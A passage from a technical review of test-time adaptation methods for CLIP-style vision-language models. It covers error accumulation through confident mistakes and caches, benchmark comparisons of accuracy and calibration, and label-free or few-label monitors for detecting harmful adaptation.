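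Assuming that all classes are equally frequent can cause errors even without a shortcut. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may fall when some classes are rare or when similar images arrive together. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Long-tailed Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* that a few classes often dominate real test data, while most methods are designed for balanced data.

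### Learning from confident images and unlearning from uncertain ones

CDIM drops its least certain images, and other methods keep a fixed share of the most certain ones. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Bilateral Information-aware Test-time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models*, found that with a fixed share, the model became increasingly confident about some images it had misclassified, which they describe as overfitting to atypical features. They also found that the best share differed between datasets.

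Their method, BITTA, minimises entropy on images the model classifies confidently and maximises it on the most uncertain ones. They justify the second step by observing that raising the entropy of uncertain images also raised it for confidently misclassified ones. They think the same noise makes some images hard to classify and others easy to misclassify.

BITTA sets the entropy threshold for confident images from the number of classes $K$. As a fraction of the maximum entropy, it is

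$$-0.00038\,K + 0.83$$

This gives a threshold of about 0.83 for ten classes and 0.45 for a thousand. Sun and colleagues fitted the line to data, and it can't hold for every $K$ because the threshold becomes negative above roughly 2,200 classes.

According to a secondary summary of the paper, adding BITTA to BATCLIP raises accuracy by 1.44 points on CIFAR-10-C, 1.41 on CIFAR-100-C and 0.82 on ImageNet-C. If these figures are right, the finding about overconfidence is more important than the accuracy gain.

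BITTA might sometimes reduce reliance on the background. The two-cue model classifies the waterbird on land as a landbird with 62% confidence, so the prediction's entropy is 0.66, close to the maximum of 0.69. BITTA would not learn from this prediction and might raise its entropy, which would narrow the gap between the weights. But if a typical forest raised the confidence to 95%, the entropy would be 0.20, and BITTA would learn from the error. This second case is a serious concern because Lee and colleagues found that the most confident predictions in the worst group of Waterbirds were the least accurate.

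### Caches that store mistakes

Methods that cache past images leave CLIP's parameters unchanged, so they can't collapse in the way Tent does, but they can reuse an error. TDA, a common method of this type, stores a few confident images per class and adds to the score of class $c$

$$\alpha \sum_{i\in \text{cache}_c} e^{-\beta\,(1 - v\cdot v_i)}$$

where $v$ is the new image's vector and $v_i$ a stored one. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), TDA stores up to three images per class with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 5$. (It also has a second cache, for evidence against a class.)

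Suppose CLIP classifies a gull in a forest as a landbird with 88% confidence, and TDA stores the image under that label. The waterbird cache holds an image of a gull at sea. The next image shows another gull in a forest, and CLIP alone would favor "waterbird" by 0.5 logits. The new image has a similarity of 0.9 to the stored forest gull and 0.7 to the gull at sea, so the cache adds 1.21 to the "landbird" logit and 0.45 to the "waterbird" logit. This changes the prediction to "landbird" with 57% confidence, so the first mistake causes a second even though no model parameter has changed.

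Whether such errors multiply depends partly on which prediction the method stores. The method in *Retrieval Geometry Shapes Cache-Based Clip Adaptation* (2026) labels each stored image with unmodified CLIP's prediction, not the cache-assisted one. A wrong entry can make later answers wrong, but it can't change the labels stored with later images. It can still affect which images are stored, because the method uses existing entries to decide what to admit. The number of errors in the cache therefore depends on CLIP's accuracy and on which images the method admits.

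*Mitigating Cache Noise in Test-Time Adaptation for Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses wrong labels in the cache. Wrong labels distort the stored representation of a class, and comparing a new image with individual entries is very sensitive to outliers. The paper's method, CRG, learns small corrections that bring the cached class vectors closer to the text vectors, and it models each class as a Gaussian distribution. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on 13 benchmarks. A Gaussian reduces the influence of an isolated mistake, but a shortcut may produce many similar mistakes. Gulls in forests, for example, resemble one another and can form a compact group under the wrong label.

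Low entropy is a questionable criterion for admitting images, for the same reason it was a questionable filter for Tent. *Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations* (2025) therefore also checks whether predictions are consistent. This should remove some accidental errors, but a prediction based on a forest may still be consistent if the forest fills most of the image.

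Confident mistakes can also stay in the cache for a long time. *Towards Purified Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), which deals with pictures of several objects, reports that as the cache fills with confident images, a new image needs lower entropy to enter, so later images rarely get in. To fix this, the paper multiplies an entry's entropy by $e^{(t-\delta)/\delta}$, where $t$ is its time in the cache and $\delta$ is a constant. An entry with an entropy of 0.20 counts as 0.54 when $t = 2\delta$, so a newer image can replace it more easily. This eventually removes old mistakes, but it also removes old correct entries, and the replacement may repeat the mistake.

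### Resets, slow updates and outside anchors

Resetting after every image is the most reliable way to stop errors from accumulating. MEMO does this, and in the single-image tests with the ResNet-50 it never fell more than three points below the unadapted model on any kind of damage. However, it gained only 0.6 points on average, while DeYO, which keeps its changes, gained almost 14 despite failing under fog. Resets also do not prevent a harmful update on the current image, as the results of MEMO and TPT on Waterbirds showed.

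Resetting the model less often keeps more of the benefit of adaptation, but someone has to decide when to reset. The tests of BATCLIP and CDIM reset the model exactly when the type of image corruption changed, for example from noise to blur, but there is no signal of that change when a camera is in use.

Slower updates give a user more time to notice a problem. In the two-cue model, reducing the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 increases the number of minority images needed for the gap to reach 0.78 from ten to about a hundred. But the gap still moves in the same direction, and useful adaptation slows by the same factor. Averaging over time doesn't guarantee stability either. CoTTA learns from a slowly changing average of its own past parameters, yet when Kim and colleagues ran it without resets, it scored below unadapted CLIP on all three datasets. They used the default settings, and CoTTA was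 designed for ordinary classifiers, so better tuning might help.

An outside anchor ties the model to something that adaptation doesn't change. CDIM uses DINO v2, while *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses CLIP's original text knowledge. The latter method improved results whether a batch contained a few classes or all of them, while competing methods lost accuracy in at least one of these cases. Such an anchor can keep a model from drifting away from its starting point, but if the original CLIP already associates forests with landbirds, staying close to it preserves that association.

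To protect against spurious features, the anchor has to supply information that CLIP's predictions don't determine. The object outlines in SEraser and SegDebias come closer to this than DINO's class vectors in CDIM, because a segmenter can find the bird without using CLIP's prediction of its class.

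## Comparisons under equal conditions, and ways to detect harmful adaptation

Most of the figures so far come from papers that introduce a method and compare it with others. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, point out that such papers often reuse published results for the other methods, even when the model files, prompts or test procedures differ. They therefore reran eight episodic and seven online methods with shared code, mainly on CLIP.

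### Fifteen methods on fifteen datasets

The episodic methods all received the same 64 views of each image, and the online methods received the images one at a time in the same order. Every method started from the same model and the prompt "a photo of a ...", and used the settings its developers recommend. The test data were ImageNet, four variants of it, and ten specialised collections, such as pets, cars and satellite images.

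Later methods improved only slightly on TPT, the 2022 method that tunes the prompt for each image. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, unadapted CLIP averaged 55.8% accuracy on the specialised datasets and TPT averaged 57.8%. None of the six later episodic methods tested with this encoder beat TPT on these datasets, and the method ZERO scored slightly below unadapted CLIP. On ImageNet and its variants, TPT raised average accuracy from 44.2% to 47.2%, and the best later method reached 48.1%.

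Online methods did better on the specialised datasets, where the best, ECALP, reached 59.4%. Sheng and colleagues write that online methods consistently beat episodic ones on such data, but with this encoder three of the seven online methods scored below TPT. TDA leads TPT by 0.3 points only because of the satellite images, since both average 61.1% over the other nine datasets.

Results also depend on the starting model. Of the seven episodic methods tested on SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP but trained with a different loss, only TPT raised average accuracy on the specialised datasets, and only by 0.2 points. DPE, an online method, raised ordinary CLIP's accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered the accuracy of a version hardened against adversarial attacks from 36.2% to 18.2%. On pets, the hardened model's accuracy fell from 76.0% to 2.8%.

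### Calibration and unfamiliar images

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Every adaptation method for which Sheng and colleagues report this error raised it on average. The table gives results in percent for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. C-TPT adds a term to TPT's loss to limit overconfidence, TPS shifts the text vectors instead of the prompt, and ECALP passes labels between similar images.

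| Method | Accuracy, specialised | ECE, specialised | Accuracy, ImageNet and variants | ECE, ImageNet and variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | 55.84 | 5.70 | 44.19 | 6.07 |
| TPT | 57.80 | 11.30 | 47.21 | 16.44 |
| C-TPT | 57.37 | 6.61 | 46.24 | 12.01 |
| TPS | 56.86 | 21.16 | 47.03 | 36.50 |
| TDA | 58.10 | 9.21 | 45.78 | 11.53 |
| ECALP | 59.38 | 32.21 | 46.06 | 52.95 |

ECALP's accuracy and calibration error on the ImageNet datasets add up to 99%, which suggests that it gives nearly every answer with almost full confidence. Part of this confidence comes from the scale of its scores. Dividing them all by a larger temperature would lower the confidence without changing any answer.

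Good calibration does not rule out a shortcut, because calibration error averages over groups. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, all with 95% confidence, and is right on 940 of 950 majority images but only 10 of 50 minority images. It is right 95% of the time overall, so its calibration error is zero, although it is badly overconfident about the minority images.

Adaptation also made CLIP slightly worse at detecting images that belong to none of the classes it can choose from. Sheng and colleagues removed half of the classes from the list of possible answers and tested whether CLIP was less confident about images from the removed classes. With episodic methods, the AUC fell from 66.2% to between 62.1% and 65.6%. Guessing would give 50%.

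In the paper's tests on adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to cause errors, unadapted CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder classified 1.8% of the images correctly, TPT 1.9%, and ZERO 37.7%. These results don't fit the paper's summary that accuracy gains often reduce trustworthiness. However, the attacks targeted unadapted CLIP, so an attacker who knew that ZERO was in use might cause more errors.

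For online methods, by contrast, mixing adversarial images into the stream lowered average accuracy by more than one point in five of eight tests. Unadapted CLIP scored the same with and without them, so the figures evidently cover only the normal images. On satellite images, the accuracy of one version of DMN, which stores features of past images, fell from 35.8% to 14.8%. Sheng and colleagues suspect that some methods store the adversarial images and later use them as examples of the wrong class, like the forest gull in the earlier cache example.

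### Which kind of update helps CLIP

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* also uses shared code to compare more than 20 methods on CLIP ViT-B/16. It groups them by whether they change the model's parameters, a memory of earlier images, or only the current prediction. The table shows average accuracy in percent for some of these methods. OnZeta and BCA both keep running statistics about the stream.

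| Method | What it changes | ImageNet variants | Specialised datasets | Damaged ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | nothing | 57.20 | 63.76 | 25.51 |
| TPT | prompt | 59.91 | 64.99 | 25.55 |
| TPS | class vectors | 63.01 | 65.17 | 27.43 |
| DeYO | normalisation layers | 57.86 | 64.33 | 34.98 |
| OnZeta | memory | 59.86 | 69.39 | 29.38 |
| BCA | memory | 57.56 | 63.18 | 3.93 |
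| ZERO | prediction only | 60.93 | 64.11 | 22.95 |

No kind of update was best everywhere. Memory helped most on the specialised datasets, where earlier images can show what an unusual class looks like. Adapting the normalisation layers helped most with damaged images, because noise and blur change the statistics that those layers control. A method can fail badly in conditions that don't suit it, as BCA did on damaged images.

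The study also varied one part of TPT and TPS at a time. Changing the learning rate shifted accuracy by up to 5.3 points for TPT and 7.1 for TPS. Using more views added 3.8 points for TPT and 7.5 for TPS, and keeping only confident views added about 3.0 and 7.8. The paper concludes that the information drawn from test images matters more than the strength of the update. This is clearly true of TPS, which gained less than 0.8 points from further gradient steps. For TPT, taking 20 steps instead of one raised accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1%, slightly more than the gain from extra views, but took 15 times as long.

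Carrying TPT's updates over without any reset was disastrous. Accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended near 3%.

Neither comparison measured worst-group accuracy or included a dataset built to test spurious correlations. Some images in ImageNet-A have unusual backgrounds, but they are difficult for other reasons too. The 2026 study warns that adaptation may amplify a model's biases but does not measure this. Its finding about extra views may not hold for images with misleading backgrounds, because taking more crops of a spider on a beach can also produce more crops of sand. Measuring worst-group accuracy would be fairly easy, because it requires only the usual class labels and a label for the spurious feature in each test image.

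### An earlier benchmark with spurious correlations

*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier benchmark for ordinary classifiers, included spurious correlations. It compared nine methods, none of which handled all common kinds of change in the data. The methods improved accuracy on damaged images and new styles, but did worse than random guessing on ColoredMNIST. A classifier that relies on colour can score below chance on that dataset even before adaptation, so the result shows that adaptation failed to remove the shortcut, but not necessarily that it strengthened it.

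The benchmark also showed that classifiers trained on heavily altered images were more robust before adaptation but less accurate after it than classifiers trained with little or no alteration.

Choosing a method's settings is another difficulty, because each update in a stream depends on the batches before it. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński (2024) tested several ways to choose them. Only those that used some labelled test images or the original training data worked consistently. The only method that tolerated poor settings resets the model at every step. Published results can therefore be better than what a user without labels would get, which makes it more important to notice when adaptation goes wrong.

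### Signs of harm without labels

A user can track how often the model predicts each class. If most predictions suddenly fall into a few classes, the model has probably collapsed, unless the images have changed. Running an unadapted copy of the model alongside the adapted one shows which predictions adaptation has changed. A person could then inspect the images on which the two models disagree, since the disagreement alone doesn't show which model is right.

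Confidence may also help detect harmful adaptation. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* reports a correlation of −0.93 between a batch's entropy and its accuracy, so batches with uncertain predictions usually contained more errors. But a correlation across batches doesn't show that confidence identifies the errors within a batch, and confidence did not identify them in the worst group of Waterbirds.

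A more direct check would remove the object from some test images and compare the model's answers with and without it. If the adapted model gives the same answer more often than the unadapted model does, it may have come to rely more on the background. Wu and Cai used a similar comparison to study CLIP's shortcuts before adaptation. Using this check as a monitor would require a segmenter and a user who knows which object matters, and it would still need to be tested.

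### An alarm based on confidence

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, turn confidence into an alarm with a statistical guarantee. They tested it on ordinary image classifiers. The monitor flags a prediction if its uncertainty, one minus the highest class probability, exceeds a threshold. The error rate then satisfies

$$P(\text{wrong}) = P(\text{flagged}) - P(\text{flagged, right}) + P(\text{unflagged, wrong})$$

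Without labels, a user can measure only the share of flagged predictions. The monitor estimates the second term from 1,000 labelled images from the original data and leaves out the third, which gives a lower bound:

$$P_{\text{test}}(\text{wrong}) \ge P_{\text{test}}(\text{flagged}) - P_{\text{original}}(\text{flagged, right})$$

The bound holds as long as any increase in correct but flagged predictions is no larger than the share of unflagged errors. Checking this assumption requires test labels. Schirmer and colleagues report that the assumption held in nearly all their tests.

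The monitor raises an alarm when the bound, after allowing for sampling error, exceeds the error rate on the original data by more than a chosen tolerance, normally five percentage points. If the assumption holds, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 20%, however long the stream runs. After each update, the monitor recalculates its threshold using the labelled images. The alarm can therefore still work when a method like Tent raises all confidence levels, provided that wrong predictions remain less confident than correct ones.

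In tests with Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT, the alarm went off within 25 steps on ImageNet images with severe noise and did not go off on clean ones. It also detected a collapse that Schirmer and colleagues caused by giving Tent a very high learning rate. For methods that adapt only the last layer, confidence worked poorly, and the distance between an image and the nearest class prototype worked better.

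### Confident errors and small groups

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. Suppose that on the original data the model is wrong 5% of the time, and the monitor flags 8% of predictions, half of which are correct. The model is then used at a lake where 30% of the images show gulls in front of trees. It classifies all of these gulls as landbirds with 95% confidence, which is too high for the monitor to flag. On the other images, the model and monitor perform as before.

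The true error rate is now 33.5%, but the monitor flags only 5.6% of predictions. The lower bound on the error rate is therefore $5.6\% - 4\% = 1.6\%$, which is correct but far below the 10% needed for an alarm. Confident errors make the assumption easier to satisfy, because they count as unflagged errors.

Choosing a new threshold doesn't solve this problem. A collapsed model also misclassifies the labelled images, which probably explains why the monitor detects it. But if the background usually matches the bird in those images, a model that relies more on the background can still classify them well.

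With a labelled set that includes enough waterbirds on land, the user could measure the adapted model's worst-group accuracy after each update without labelling the incoming images. However, this works only for shortcuts that somebody has thought of, and the stored images may differ from the incoming ones.

An overall error estimate can also hide harm to a small group, even if every label is available. In *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, Tent lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds while average accuracy hardly changed, so an alarm based on the average would have behaved almost identically with and without Tent. The monitor also compares the adapted model's performance on new images with the original model's performance on the original data. An alarm therefore means that accuracy has become too low, possibly because the new images are harder rather than because of adaptation.

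Harm that begins later in the stream takes longer to detect because the monitor averages errors from the start. If the error rate is 5% for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 25%, the running average takes about another 333 batches to reach 10%. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that delays may be too long where missing a failure is much worse than a false alarm.

### Paying for a few labels

In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a few test labels to decide whether to adapt. Their method, PORTAL, compares several candidates, such as the unchanged model and a version with new normalisation statistics. All candidates make their predictions before PORTAL requests any labels. PORTAL divides each batch into images whose labels it may request and images it must classify, and it chooses one candidate to classify the second group.

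PORTAL groups images by the answers that the candidates give. If $w_s$ is the share of images with pattern $s$, and $\theta_{s,c}$ is the estimated probability that an image with this pattern belongs to class $c$, then candidate $a$, which answers $p_{sa}$, has an expected accuracy of

$$A_a = \sum_s w_s\,\theta_{s,\,p_{sa}}$$

Only images on which the candidates disagree can affect the choice. PORTAL requests the labels most likely to change it, and stops when no rival could overtake the leader with the labels left in the budget. It also stops when another label would cost more than it could gain. For a single rival that trails by an estimated $d$, with a standard deviation of $s$ in that estimate, the expected gain from all further labels is at most

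$$\frac{\sqrt{d^2+s^2}-d}{2}$$

With a lead of four points and a standard deviation of three, that is half a point.

The benefit was largest when adaptation was harmful. On PACS images that arrived one class at a time, new normalisation statistics and averaging over mirrored images lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 50.9% to 22.6%, while PORTAL reached 51.3%. In a separate PACS test, always using the alternative candidate lost 5.8 points, while using three labels per batch to decide whether to use it gained 2.3 points.

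Selection is less useful when one candidate is reliably better. On damaged ImageNet images, always using the alternative gained 1.4 points, while selection gained only 0.6. Small differences are also hard to detect. In one comparison, selection still had a 24% to 39% chance of choosing the worse candidate after 75 labels. With CLIP, PORTAL matched the accuracy of averaging eight views while using an average of 1.4 labels per stream on PACS and 7.4 on Office-Home. These tests show that PORTAL rarely uses unnecessary labels, but they don't show that it would detect a harmful update to CLIP.

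Labels from earlier batches can lead PORTAL to make the wrong choice if conditions change. When a simulation reversed the relation between predictions and true classes, PORTAL requested no new labels and kept its old choice, and its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 22.5%. Giving older labels less weight restored accuracy to 67.7%. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested a version that requests labels periodically, even when the choice seems settled.

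Unlike the confidence monitor, PORTAL can detect a confident error, because a label identifies the gull as a waterbird regardless of the model's confidence. But PORTAL is unlikely to request that label if the adapted and unadapted models both classify the gull as a landbird. It can therefore detect harm that adaptation adds, but may miss a shortcut that all the candidates share.

PORTAL's choice also depends on overall accuracy, so it would accept an update that corrects seven landbirds but misclassifies three gulls. To correct this, the person who labels each bird could also record the background, and PORTAL could then compare the candidates' accuracy on each combination of bird and background. Zhang and colleagues don't propose this, and it would need many more labels. If 5% of the images are minority images, 75 randomly chosen images would include only about four of them.
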